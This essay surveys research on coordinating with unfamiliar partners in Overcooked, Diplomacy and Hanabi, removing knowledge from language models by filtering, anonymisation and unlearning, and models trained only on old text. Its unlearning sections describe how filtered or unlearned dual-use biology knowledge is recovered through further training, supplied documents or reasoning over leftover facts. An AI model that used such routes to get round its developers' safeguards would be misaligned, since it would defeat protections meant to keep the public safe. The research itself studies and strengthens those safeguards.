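*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) reduced the problem to a game with ten identical levers. Two strangers each choose a lever, and they score 1 point if they choose the same one. Thinking harder does not help, because any argument for one lever applies equally to the others.

Suppose, then, that k conventions are equally good and that nothing in D favours any of them. Let K be the one people use and A the reasoner's answer. By the data processing inequality, A carries no information about K, so:

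P(A = K) = 1/k, however long the reasoner computes

Observation needed to settle K = log₂ k bits

With ten levers, the chance of matching the partner's choice is 0.1, and the reasoner lacks about 3.3 bits of information. It can get them by watching its partner pull a lever once, if the partner always pulls the same one. For choosing which side of the road to drive on, the chance is one half and the reasoner lacks 1 bit.

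Each additional independent convention multiplies the odds against guessing them all correctly, but only adds to the number of bits needed to specify them. The chance of guessing 20 independent two-way conventions is 1 in 1,048,576, but 20 bits of information are enough to specify them all. A code that pairs 1,000 words with 1,000 meanings has 1,000 × 999 × … × 1 possible versions. Identifying the right one takes about 8,500 bits, or roughly a kilobyte, provided the observations make clear which word goes with which meaning. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022) makes the same point about real languages, noting that agents that learned to talk through self-play would almost certainly not end up speaking English.

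Real observations are noisier, but a majority vote can correct for the noise, as it did with the traces of the coin toss. If people follow a two-way convention 90% of the time, the majority of three observations will identify it with 97% probability. A player can also learn from failed attempts. If their partner always pulls the same one of ten levers and the player sees only the score, finding that lever takes 5.5 tries on average.

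In a simulated town with ten cars, Lerer and Peysakhovich found that self-play taught cars to avoid each other, but different training runs settled on different sides of the road. Adding a small number of observations of the existing traffic steered training to the correct side, although the same observations were too few to teach driving by imitation alone.

### Diplomacy and the problem of silent allies

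Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players compete for control of Europe. They give their orders at the same time and often need each other's help to attack. In the "no-press" version, they cannot talk. In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained a program, DORA, to play this version without using any human games. A player often has more than 10²⁰ possible actions in a turn, so one network proposes a short list and another estimates how good the resulting positions are. DORA computes an approximate equilibrium among the listed actions, then looks for better ones by changing the orders of neighbouring units. Both networks train on the result.

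DORA beat top human players in a two-player version, France against Austria, with an average score of 78% over 26 games after an adjustment for luck. That version is zero-sum, so the result resembles the one in Go.

For the full game, Bakhtin and colleagues placed one copy of a program among six copies of another. If the programs were equally good and compatible, the single copy would score one seventh, or 14.3%. Two of the other programs, DipNet and SearchBot, served as substitutes for human players because they had learned from human games.

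| Single player | Six other players | Single player's score |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA | DipNet | 22.8% |
| SearchBot | DipNet | 49.4% |
| DORA, first run | DORA, second run | 7.5% |
| DORA, second run | DORA, first run | 3.2% |

Bakhtin and colleagues attributed these scores to the game having several incompatible equilibria. One unit can support another's attack only if the two orders match exactly, so allies who cannot talk must still agree on which unit attacks and which supports. The two DORA runs are the best evidence for this, since they shared the same rules and training method but still scored badly when they played each other. The evidence about human-like play is more mixed. DORA scored above one seventh among copies of DipNet, a weak player, and only slightly below that among copies of SearchBot.

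Training on human games seems to have helped a third program play among SearchBots but not among DORAs. The program used much the same learning method as DORA, but it started from networks trained on human games and kept drawing its candidate actions from the human-trained network. It scored 36.3% among six SearchBots, over three times DORA's score, but only 3.2% among six DORAs.

### Overcooked and the problem of one partner

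In the video game Overcooked, players cook meals together in a shared kitchen. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, built a simple version in which two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait, put the soup in a dish and deliver it for 20 points. They trained some agents by self-play or in small populations of agents, and others with a model of a human partner that imitated recorded human games. They had about 16 recordings for each of five kitchens, and used half to train this model and half to train a separate simulated human for testing all the agents.

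The self-play agents scored very well when paired with copies of themselves. When paired with the simulated human, they struggled to match even an agent that only imitated people, while the agents trained with the human model did much better. Carroll and colleagues then had 60 people play all five kitchens, each person paired with one type of agent. The agent trained with the human model scored significantly higher overall (p = 0.01 against self-play). It had the highest score in three kitchens and scored about the same as the best other agent in the remaining two.

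The difference was smaller than in simulation, perhaps because real people learn to work around a partner's habits. Carroll and colleagues had excluded 41 games in which the person did not seem to be cooperating or the recording was broken. With those games included, the advantage over self-play fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.06).

Carroll and colleagues' explanation was that an agent trained with copies of itself has, in effect, a bad model of people. In one kitchen, the self-play agents used only the top pot, and waited beside it while the human filled the bottom one. In a ring-shaped kitchen, they usually allowed for movement in only one direction during a given part of the task, and kept colliding with people until the people gave way. The ring-shaped kitchen is close to the convention calculation with k = 2. Carroll and colleagues acknowledged that an agent trained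 on a wide enough variety of kitchens might recover most of the lost performance without human data.

An agent also cannot work out a partner's tastes from the rules. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a two-ingredient version of the game in which a person who disliked onions tried to make tomato soup, and an agent trained without human partners added onions to it. The agent could have inferred the preference from the person's movements.

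### Conventions that are not arbitrary

The calculation assumes that the options are equally good and look alike, which is often untrue of real options. Hu and colleagues gave a second lever game, in which players score only if they choose the same lever. Nine levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. Strangers who pick at random from the nine better levers score only 1/9 on average. They should both choose the tenth, because it is the only one that stands out, and Hu and colleagues' training method finds this solution without any data about people. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Benintendi, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2026) describes agents trained to direct their attention to the same conspicuous objects in a scene, which improved their results with unfamiliar partners.

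Bodies and physics also make some conventions more likely than others. Counting in tens presumably comes from having ten fingers, and the working day has to fit around sleep. If one of ten conventions has a probability of 55% and the other nine have 5% each, the best guess is right 55% of the time, compared with 10% if all ten were equally likely, and the missing information falls from 3.3 bits to 2.4.

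But a reasoner benefits only if its data include whatever makes the option stand out. A system with no information about hands has no reason to expect people to count in tens. Hu and colleagues note that focal points, the choices people converge on because each expects the others to make them, usually depend on labels and a shared background. Two people who lose each other in New York may think of the same meeting place, but only because they know something about the city.

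Salience also leaves many conventions undecided, and people often settle on different ones. Some societies have counted in twenties, and about a third of the world's population lives in countries that drive on the left. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) tested agents with 25 people in the ring-shaped kitchen and found that the people followed several different conventions, so there was no single human convention for an agent to deduce.

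A developer could run a similar test on machines by training a system from scratch several times. If the runs disagree, as they did about the Ruy Lopez, the rules alone probably don't determine the answer. Agreement would be weaker evidence that they do, because all the runs might share a bias from the training method.

### Playing with strangers in 2025 and 2026

Newer systems do much better with unfamiliar partners, partly because they rely less on guessing. The agent in *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) learns several types of partner strategy before play, then identifies its partner's type during the game. It collaborated effectively with a range of people in Overcooked. In *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026) also report good results with human partners, although their agents trained without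 any and were instead exposed to many kinds of flawed play. This supports Carroll and colleagues' suggestion that variety might make up for missing human data. These results are consistent with the 1/k limit, since an agent that can respond to either direction around a kitchen can wait to see which one the person takes instead of guessing.

General-purpose language models have recently overtaken the specialised methods on some of these tasks. Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, gave models two hours to write a program that would cooperate with an unfamiliar partner in a harder version of Overcooked. The models had no internet access and could test their programs only with copies of those programs. Across six kitchens, ordinary self-play agents averaged 145 to 195 points with copies of themselves, but −81 to 40 with agents from other training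 runs. Programs by Claude Fable 5.1 averaged 134 to 231 with copies of themselves and 130 to 218 with programs from its other runs.

However, these models had read a great deal of human text, so they may have shared ideas about what a sensible cook does, as Chirra and colleagues acknowledge. Chirra and colleagues also found that GPT-6 Astra could not name any of the six kitchens but still beat the older methods in them, so memorised solutions are unlikely to explain the whole result.

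An experiment with the card game Hanabi measured how much it helps to be told the conventions other players use. Players in Hanabi see everyone's cards except their own and give each other a limited number of hints, and the maximum score is 25. Many people play by a published set of conventions for what hints mean. One of the older self-play methods scored 24.12 with itself, but 5.19 with a bot that follows those conventions. Fable's programs scored 14.87 with the bot, and 20.25 when Fable had a written description of the conventions. The three other models gained between 5.8 and 11.1 points from the description.

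The models earned 83% to 89% of the available points when asked to recall the conventions, so they already knew much of what the description contained. Much of its value may have been in specifying which conventions to use. When the models played with bots that had learned from records of ordinary human games, the same description slightly raised the scores of two models and slightly lowered those of the other two, perhaps because not all the people in those records had followed the conventions it described.

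## Language models with knowledge removed, then given documents or time to reason

A language model learns language by reading what people have written, so it cannot learn from games against itself, as AlphaZero did. To remove a piece of knowledge, a developer therefore has to filter the training text or change the weights afterwards. Researchers have tried both, mostly for security or privacy. Some have then tested how much of the removed knowledge a model recovers when it can read a document or reason from the facts it still stores.

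### Filtering a subject out of the training text

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models from scratch on text filtered to remove dual-use biology, which people could use for harm as well as for good. They wanted a safeguard for open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify.

O'Brien and colleagues filtered the training documents in two stages. First, a program searched every document for terms on a blocklist, which another language model had compiled from about 24,000 documents on the subject. Around 92% of the training documents contained too few of these terms to need further checking, so they were kept. A small classifier, trained partly on examples labelled by experts, then decided which of the others to keep. The filtering took less than 1% of the computation needed for training. In the strictest version, the researchers skipped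 the classifier and removed every document the blocklist had flagged, which was 8.42% of the documents in the main training set.

Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on 550 billion tokens. To measure the models' knowledge, O'Brien and colleagues started with an existing multiple-choice test. They found that always picking the longest of the four answers scored 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing, so they dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a version that scored each answer by the probability the model assigned to it, without ever showing the model the options together. The filtered models scored about the same as chance on this version. Their scores on tests of general knowledge and common sense did not noticeably fall.

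A model with a low score could still store the knowledge but fail to use it. O'Brien and colleagues helped to rule this out by comparing filtering with circuit breaking, a method applied after training that scrambles a model's internal processing of unwanted material. Circuit breaking lowered biology scores about as much as filtering did. After both kinds of model were trained further on ordinary Wikipedia text, the models with circuit breaking soon began answering the biology questions again, so they must have stored the answers all along, while the filtered models' scores did not change.

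Filtered models also resisted further training on the removed subject for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much as models with safeguards added after training. O'Brien and colleagues conceded that this is not a lot of training in absolute terms, since anyone able to run 100 steps could probably run thousands, although good text on the subject might be hard to get.

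Supplying documents undid the filtering much more easily. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of 1,000 biology papers. The questions were meant to be hard for a non-expert without the abstract and trivial with it. When the prompt included the abstract, the filtered models answered well, as did the unfiltered model. The claim that the filtered models lack the knowledge is therefore true when the toolset T is empty but false when T contains the right abstract. Circuit breaking made models worse at using the abstract, but no combination of defences withstood both further training and an abstract at once.

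Each abstract answered its question outright, so this test measured reading comprehension. It shows little about whether a filtered model could find the right paper or combine several to reach an answer. O'Brien and colleagues saw an advantage in the result as well as a weakness, because a company could keep sensitive material in a separate library and connect the model to it only for users it trusts.

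Anthropic and several other large developers have said that they filter harmful material from their training text, but O'Brien and colleagues reported that none had given precise details of what they removed or how they judged the result.

Filtering would probably not work as well on knowledge of people. Other researchers had found that removing toxic text did not reliably make models safer, and O'Brien and colleagues suspected that filtering works best on precise facts that come from a small part of the training text. Knowledge of how people think and behave is imprecise and spread across much of the training text, so a blocklist that caught every document about people would leave very little to train on.

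### Removing names instead of subjects

In *Knowledgeless Language Models*, Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026) kept nearly all the training text but used software to replace the names of people, places and organisations with placeholders such as PERSON184. Each name kept the same placeholder throughout a document, so a model could follow who did what, but the numbering restarted with each document. A model trained on this text could learn what a biography looks like without learning the facts of anyone's life.

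The software missed 10–13% of names, and some sentences identify a person without naming them, for example by mentioning the 44th president of a very powerful country. Even so, models trained on the anonymised text scored close to chance on factual questions when given nothing to read.

Cohen and colleagues trained each of these models alongside an ordinary one with the same design and amount of text. They then tested both with passages that a search program had retrieved from Wikipedia. These are the results for models with 1.7 billion parameters, trained on 10 billion tokens:

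| Test | Ordinary model: score | Anonymised model: score | Ordinary model: declined to answer | Anonymised model: declined to answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER (checking claims) | 79.6 | 84.2 | 13% | 20% |
| Natural Questions | 35.7 | 44.9 | 11% | 19% |
| TriviaQA | 52.8 | 63.4 | 10% | 17% |

The anonymised model's advantage was larger when the search missed the key passage (62.7 against 54.3) than when the search found it (89.4 against 86.1). Cohen and colleagues attribute this to an ordinary model's tendency to fall back on what it remembers, whereas an anonymised one has learned to depend on the text it is given. When the models could choose whether to search, the anonymised ones were again more accurate and gave fewer unsupported answers.

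This weakens the suggestion, drawn from *JFinBench*, that a model that knows less might search badly. The models in that test differed in many ways besides what they knew. Cohen and colleagues compared pairs of models that differed only in the anonymisation, and the less knowledgeable model made better use of what it found. However, Cohen and colleagues used small models and trained them further on each test before measuring them.

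The anonymised models still retained the text's general information about people, along with its dates and numbers. A model might have no information about where any particular person worked but still have learned that a working day lasts about eight hours.

### Deducing a deleted fact from the facts that remain

Retraining a model from scratch is expensive, so developers who want to remove knowledge from a model usually try unlearning, adjusting its weights until it no longer produces the unwanted answer. Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, pointed out that the deleted fact may follow from other facts the model still stores.

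Let K be the set of facts a model stores, R a set of rules for deducing facts from each other, and U the facts that an unlearning method removes. Write Ω(K, R) for everything that follows from K by using the rules any number of times. The method has deeply unlearned a fact k if:

k ∉ Ω(K ∖ U, R)

Once U is removed, nobody can deduce k from what is left. U is a minimal deep unlearning set if k could still be deduced after removing only some of its members.

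Wu and colleagues' example involves three people. A model stores three facts:

- Camila's child is Wyatt.
- Camila's husband is Xavier.
- Wyatt's father is Xavier.

A developer wants to remove the fact that Wyatt is Camila's child. One of the rules is that a woman's husband's children are also hers. (Real families include stepchildren, but the rule always held in Wu and colleagues' invented families.) Deleting that fact alone doesn't work, because it still follows from who Camila's husband is and who Wyatt's father is. The developer must also delete one of those two facts.

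Now suppose that the model also stores the fact that Xavier's wife is Camila. If the developer deletes Camila's husband, the model can get him back from Xavier's wife. There are now two minimal sets, and they differ in size:

- the child and father facts
- the child, husband and wife facts

Wu and colleagues scored each method on recall, the share of a minimal set that it removed, using whichever set gave the highest share. They also measured accuracy, the share of facts outside that set that the model kept. If a method removes only the child and husband facts, it has removed half of the smaller set and two thirds of the larger one, so its recall is 67%. The only fact outside the larger set is Wyatt's father, which the model keeps, so its accuracy is 100%. Despite these fairly good scores, anyone can still deduce that Wyatt is Camila's child.

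Wu and colleagues taught four language models 400 family relations among 100 invented people, then tried to remove 55 of the relations, one at a time, with four existing methods. The methods easily removed the target relation itself, but none reached 80% on both recall and accuracy. The best was gradient ascent, which runs ordinary training in reverse on the fact to be forgotten. On Llama 2 7B, one of the larger models, its accuracy was down to 77% when recall reached 80%, so removing a single relation also removed almost a quarter of the other facts. Some relations were hard to remove because they could be deduced from others in many ways, and deeply unlearning one could mean deleting more than ten facts.

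Wu and colleagues imagined an outsider who extracts the remaining facts from the model and combines them, but a model with a scratchpad can combine them itself. *REDaCT* (2026) therefore defines unlearning for reasoning models as preventing information from being revealed or "indirectly reconstructed through reasoning traces" (the scratchpad).

### Real facts and larger models

Real facts seldom follow from each other as strictly as facts about an invented family. In *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, Wei, Niu and colleagues (2025) took 200 facts already stored in each of two models, removed them by several methods, and questioned each model to find which related facts remained. They gave those related facts to a stronger reasoning model, o4-mini, which rated from 0 to 5 how confidently it could infer the deleted fact.

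One deleted fact was that the architecture firm B+H designed Brookfield Place in Toronto. Unlearning raised the model's uncertainty about this from 0.25 to 1.13 bits, out of a maximum of about 1.6. But the model retained the information that the firm was known for its connection with Brookfield Office Properties, and that this company owned Brookfield Place. Those facts don't prove who designed the building, but o4-mini could use them to guess correctly.

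When Wei and colleagues took related facts into account, the measured effectiveness of unlearning fell by at least 20% in most cases and by over 30% in more than half. The methods that did well usually did so by damaging the model's knowledge of neighbouring facts. On Llama 3 8B, the most effective method scored 0.904 out of 1 but changed the model's answers about more than 80% of those facts.

The judge, o4-mini, was more capable than the models whose knowledge had been removed, so these scores reflect what a good reasoner could infer from the remaining facts. The models themselves might have missed some of those inferences. But o4-mini also sometimes overlooked a chain of steps that human judges noticed.

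Several of the same researchers later tried to do the job properly. Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, worked with facts from the Harry Potter books. A model that has forgotten that Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings can work it out if it remembers that they have the same father. Wang and colleagues searched each model for such supporting facts and then removed either all of them or the cheapest selection that would break every chain they had found, much as an army might look for the fewest bridges to blow up. For Gemma 4 31B, with gradient ascent as the unlearning method, the results were:

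| Facts removed | Weakening of supporting chains | Neighbouring answers unchanged | Reasoning test |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.814 |
| Targets only | 0.552 | 0.888 | 0.740 |
| Targets and all supporting facts | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Targets and the cheapest selection | 0.690 | 0.905 | 0.698 |

Removing all the supporting facts broke every chain, but the model also stopped working. Removing a minimal selection of them kept the model working but left many chains partly intact. The minimal selection worked better on Qwen3.5 27B, weakening its chains by 0.926 while leaving about three quarters of its neighbouring answers unchanged.

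The method also worked less well as the number of facts to forget increased. On Qwen, the average score over five unlearning methods was 0.99 for 50 facts but 0.73 for 200. Wang and colleagues thought this might be partly because the search had missed more of the supporting chains. On Gemma, the search found 828 valid chains when it relied only on what the model wrote, and 1,376 when it also used names decoded from the model's internal activity. A developer who maps a model's knowledge only by asking it questions will therefore probably miss some of the chains that support a deleted fact.

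The scores in the table measure how confident the model remained in the supporting facts, not whether it drew the conclusion. Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing this in *Leak-Resistant Unlearning*, where they asked unlearned models questions that depend on the deleted fact without mentioning it. For example, if a model is supposed to have forgotten that Louis Joseph was a citizen of France, they might ask it on which continent he held citizenship.

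With one unlearning method on Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy fell by 59% on direct questions but only 27.6% on questions that required reasoning backwards from a false consequence. With another method, it fell by 21% on direct questions and rose by 26% on questions that applied a general rule to a case. But gradient ascent on the same model cut accuracy by 72% on direct questions and 88.6% on questions that required backwards reasoning. Indirect questions therefore don't always find more leftover knowledge than direct ones, and a developer would have to try several kinds of question.

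### Reinventing a deleted algorithm

Unlike a family relation, an algorithm can be rediscovered without any related facts, because the problem it solves largely determines what a good solution looks like. This makes it derivable, in the sense used for Go. In *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?*, Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2026) used unlearning to suppress 20 well-known algorithms, one at a time, in three models with 4 to 12 billion parameters. They then gave each model a programming problem that needed the suppressed algorithm, along with a Python interpreter and feedback on failed attempts.

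Without hints, 9 of the 20 algorithms were not recovered by any model. The models did well on simpler ones. The reasoning version of Qwen3 4B recovered Dijkstra's algorithm, which finds the shortest route through a network, in 55.5% of attempts, and Gemma 4 12B did so in 88.3%. No model recovered Strassen's fast method for multiplying matrices. When the prompt explained the missing algorithm step by step, the reasoning version of Qwen3 4B and Gemma 4 12B each solved all 20 problems at least once, so unlearning had not destroyed their ability to program.

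Time to reason seems to have helped. Averaged over the 20 algorithms, the reasoning version of Qwen3 4B succeeded in 30.1% of attempts and the ordinary version in 6.6%, although the two versions also differ in training. Feedback helped too, because without it the models wrote less after each failure and then gave up. But it raised their success rate only on algorithms they could already recover without it.

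These are small models, so their failure with Strassen's method is weak evidence about systems like the one that proved a case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture. The successes are also hard to interpret, because Zhao and colleagues could not guarantee that unlearning had erased an algorithm. A model that appeared to reinvent one might have been remembering it. In a separate test, they left the weights unchanged but prevented the models from writing an algorithm's name. This lowered success rates by 19–39%, which suggests that the models had been relying heavily on memory. Zhao and colleagues therefore treated their recovery rates as a rough upper limit on how often the models could really have invented the algorithms.

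### Telling recall from derivation

In any experiment where a model produces a missing fact after a long stretch of reasoning, the model may have worked the fact out, or the reasoning may have helped it recall something it had stored all along. If the model recalled the fact, the developer should remove it more thoroughly. If the model worked it out, the developer also has to remove the facts the model reasoned from.

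*Thinking to Recall* traced the benefit of reasoning on simple questions to extra computation and priming, and used several controls to separate the two. It also tested models whose reasoning could be switched on and off, to see whether reasoning helped more on questions that needed several steps. It found no evidence that reasoning did, but the comparison was imprecise because 903 of the 1,000 questions in that test needed only one step.

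The researchers also replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think." repeated until it was as long as the original. Compared with no reasoning, this still raised accuracy from 20.6% to 26.2% on one set of questions and from 45.7% to 55.4% on another. Writing the sentence only once helped less, so the length mattered. The sentence contains no steps toward an answer, but the model might have been carrying out hidden steps while it processed the repetitions.

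A different control gave the best evidence for recall. With its reasoning switched off, the model was given the facts it had mentioned while reasoning, except any that gave away the answer. This recovered most of the benefit of reasoning. In one case the model could not name the tenth king of Nepal until it had a list of the first nine. Those names do not determine the tenth, so the list can only have helped the model find a name it had already stored.

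*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* took a more direct approach by first testing whether each model had stored a fact. It gave the model the Wikipedia passage that led up to the fact, with reasoning switched off, and counted the fact as stored if the model usually completed it correctly. Reasoning recovered stored facts more often than others. The paper acknowledged that derivation could also explain this, because a model that has not stored a fact may also lack the facts needed to derive it. But these were simple facts with little to derive them from, and recall was the more straightforward explanation.

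They also found a case where reasoning probably helped a model recall a fact rather than deduce it. Models are often worse at answering a question in reverse, such as who first played at a certain club instead of where a certain band first played. Reasoning cut this gap from 9 points to 2 for GPT-5. But when they could choose from a list of answers, most of the models did at least as well on reversed questions as on direct ones, so they already recognised the right answer and just could not produce it.

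In the family example, if a model with a scratchpad names Wyatt as Camila's child after unlearning, the developer could test whether it deduced the answer by also removing the fact about his father. If the model still gets the answer, and has no other facts that imply it, it probably recalled the answer rather than deducing it. This test works only if the second removal is thorough, which is as hard to verify as the first. Training a model from scratch on filtered text avoids this difficulty, as does training one only on text from before an event, provided nothing later has leaked in. O'Brien and colleagues' models would be good candidates for such a test, but the team had not trained them to follow instructions, let alone to reason at length.

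### Where more thinking stops helping

If a model has stored neither a fact nor anything that implies it, more reasoning should not help. Lee, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When Thinking Is Not Enough*, looked for such cases in eight reasoning models with up to 14 billion parameters. They stopped a model partway through a hard mathematics or science problem and had it continue from there eight times. If at least one continuation reached the right answer, they assumed that the model could solve the problem from there, but not reliably. If none did, they assumed that it lacked some knowledge.

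They then compared ways of helping models that were on course for a wrong answer. They inserted either a prompt to reflect, such as "Wait, is that correct?", or relevant information that a stronger model had written without giving away the answer. As a control, they inserted information meant for a different problem.

When a model seemed to lack knowledge, relevant information helped much more than a prompt to reflect, which helped only a little, and irrelevant information hardly helped at all. Reflection mostly made a model more likely to settle on a solution it could already reach. Even the smallest models often wrote "wait" or "hmm" unprompted, so a lack of doubt did not explain their failures. Apparent gaps in knowledge were more common in science than in mathematics, as one would expect if mathematical answers follow from knowledge the model already has.

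Eight continuations are too few to be sure that a model can't reach a solution. A model that succeeds 5% of the time would fail all eight about 66% of the time (0.95⁸ ≈ 0.66). Lee and colleagues acknowledged that they were measuring what a model could reach with limited reasoning, and some of the knowledge gaps they found would presumably disappear with a larger budget. The effect of providing the relevant information is better evidence that the model lacked something.

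They then trained FlyBy-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, to ask for information it lacked. It could send questions to stronger models at any point while it reasoned. Those models did not see the original problem, and the system rejected questions that copied too much of it, so FlyBy had to work out what information it needed. On 1,158 hard problems, with eight attempts at each, it solved 46.0%, compared with 21.2% for the model it started from and 41.6% for a model more than three times its size.

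A model also has to know enough to use the help it gets. Lee and colleagues found that smaller models gained less than larger ones from the same kind of relevant information, even though they had more gaps in their knowledge. Cohen and colleagues' results with anonymised models suggest that a model can use documents well without knowing facts about particular people and places. The proposals for domain-restricted models would require a model that lacks a general understanding of people, and neither study tested one.

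## Language models trained only on old text

Training a new model only on text from before a certain date, its knowledge cutoff, tests reconstruction more directly than unlearning does. The model should have no stored knowledge of anything discovered after that date. Researchers can give it the evidence that scientists had at the time and see how close it gets to a known later discovery. If it reaches the discovery, and no later text has slipped into its training data, it must have worked the discovery out.

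Later events can also be used to check whether newer text has leaked into the training data, because many of them can't be deduced from earlier knowledge. A model with a 1930 cutoff might in principle arrive at the idea of a universal computing machine, which Alan Turing published in 1936, since the idea follows largely from mathematics that already existed. But it could not work out who won the 1936 Olympic marathon. If it names the winner, its training data probably includes text written after 1930.

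### Teaching Python to a model from 1930

*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes talkie, a model with 13 billion parameters trained on 260 billion tokens of English text published before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and case law. The researchers first measured the probability talkie assigned to nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events. The probabilities fell for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off.

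Levine and colleagues also asked talkie to write programs in Python, a language that dates from 1991. Python's notation is a convention, so a model could not work it out by reasoning from the books of 1930. They therefore put a few randomly chosen Python functions in the prompt as examples. They gave the model 100 attempts at each problem and counted the problem as solved if any attempt worked. This rule is generous, because a model that succeeds in only 1% of independent attempts has about a 63% chance of solving a problem at least once in 100 tries (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63).

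Even so, the models trained on old text solved far fewer problems than models of the same design trained on the web, which contains a lot of code. Their scores rose slowly but steadily as training computation increased. Every correct program was either a single simple line, such as one that adds two numbers, or a small change to one of the examples.

In one problem, the prompt contained a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, and talkie had to write the function that decodes it. It answered correctly by copying the encoding line and changing a plus sign to a minus sign. Levine and colleagues thought this suggested an understanding of inverse functions, but it may have taken less than that. Books from before 1931 explain how to read a shifted alphabet by shifting it back, and the encoding line already contained a minus sign elsewhere, so the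 model could have combined a stored idea with notation it had just seen. That would still be a modest case of reconstruction.

To find out how much the old text limited talkie's performance, Levine and colleagues trained a "modern twin" on web text, using the same architecture and the same amount of computation. The twin scored higher on average on standard tests. Removing questions that would make no sense to someone in 1930 roughly halved the gap, and the two models performed similarly on basic language understanding and numeracy. Levine and colleagues suspected that bad transcriptions explained part of the remaining gap. In a separate experiment, models trained on old text transcribed by conventional software learned only 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions of the same text. A simple clean-up of the software transcriptions raised this to about 70%.

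The wording of test questions also affects scores. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained TypewriterLM, a model with 7.24 billion parameters, on text from 1700 to 1913. When they rewrote a common-sense test in the style of the 1800s, for example changing "baking cookies" to "baking biscuits at the hearth", TypewriterLM's score rose from 36.2% to 40.0%, while that of a modern model, Qwen3 4B, fell from 66.2% to 54.0%. In *Chronologic*, Underwood, Qiu and colleagues (2026) built a test whose correct answers come almost entirely from texts of 1831 to 1930. On questions about knowledge and inference, talkie gave the highest probability to the right answer 44.0% of the time, compared with 34.1% for its twin. But when the models had to write their own answers, commercial models did much better than any model trained only on old text.

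### Relativity from a library of 1911

Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, proposed a much harder test early in 2026, according to Zhang's *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026). Developers would give an AI system everything people knew before 1911 and see whether it could produce general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Hassabis regarded this as a test of artificial general intelligence, and had raised a similar idea in a 2025 interview with *Time* magazine.

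The test is more reasonable than expecting a system to get relativity from a falling apple, because a library from 1911 contains evidence that separates Einstein's theory from Newton's. Mercury travels round the Sun in an ellipse that slowly turns, and astronomers had found that it turns about 43 seconds of arc per century more than Newton's theory predicts. General relativity gives the extra turn in each orbit, in radians, as:

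Δφ = 6πGM / (a(1 − e²)c²)

M is the Sun's mass, a is half the length of the ellipse, and e measures how stretched the ellipse is. For the Sun, GM/c² is about 1.48 kilometres. With a = 57.9 million kilometres and e = 0.206, Δφ is about 5.0 × 10⁻⁷ radians. Mercury completes about 415 orbits in a century, so the total is 2.1 × 10⁻⁴ radians, or 43 seconds of arc.

Mercury's orbit is evidence for general relativity over Newton's theory, whereas an apple's fall fits both about equally well. A defender of Newton could still attribute the orbit to an unseen planet near the Sun, which several astronomers had looked for. A system with only the old text would mainly lack the right idea, and perhaps the computation to find it, rather than data.

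A more detailed procedure, the Einstein Test, dates from May 2026. A committee of experts chooses a past breakthrough and assembles what people knew before it. A separate testing team then states the unsolved problem without hinting at which evidence turned out to matter. The system may ask for experiments, and the experts supply the results if scientists of the period could have obtained them. To pass, the system must produce a theory formally equivalent to the historical one, or better. The procedure does not specify how much time and computation the system may use, so it is not yet clear what a failure would rule out.

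Michael Hla tried something similar on a small scale in a 2026 project called *Machina Mirabilis*. He trained a model, GPT-1900, on text from before 1900 and gave it observations from the experiments that later led physicists to quantum theory and relativity. It sometimes answered that light consists of definite quantities of energy, and it suggested that gravity and acceleration are equivalent within a small region. Hla saw glimpses of intuition in these answers, but he thought the model was too small to reason meaningfully.

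Luo and colleagues' results give good reason to share his doubts. They gave GPT-1900, which has 3.29 billion parameters, a set of difficult school science questions, and it scored 23.9%, about what guessing would achieve with four options. They also noted that the model had learned to follow instructions from answers that a modern language model wrote freely, so it may have picked up some modern physics from those answers.

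The choice of observations in a prompt also gives the model information. Suppose physicists in 1900 had 100 open puzzles, three of which pointed to the new theories. There are 161,700 ways to choose three puzzles from 100, so a prompt that presents only the right three supplies about 17 bits of information that nobody had at the time.

### Text from after the cutoff

When asked who was president of the United States in 1936 and which important laws he had signed, talkie named Franklin D. Roosevelt and listed the National Recovery Act, the Agricultural Adjustment Act and the Emergency Banking Act. A model trained only on text up to 1930 might have predicted that Roosevelt, then governor of New York, would become president, but it could hardly have predicted the names of those laws.

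Levine and colleagues used a program to catch anachronistic phrases in the training documents, but some later text got through. An earlier version of talkie with 7 billion parameters learned about Roosevelt's presidency, and the 13-billion-parameter version also learned some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Later text can get in through misdated documents, or introductions and footnotes that editors added to old books.

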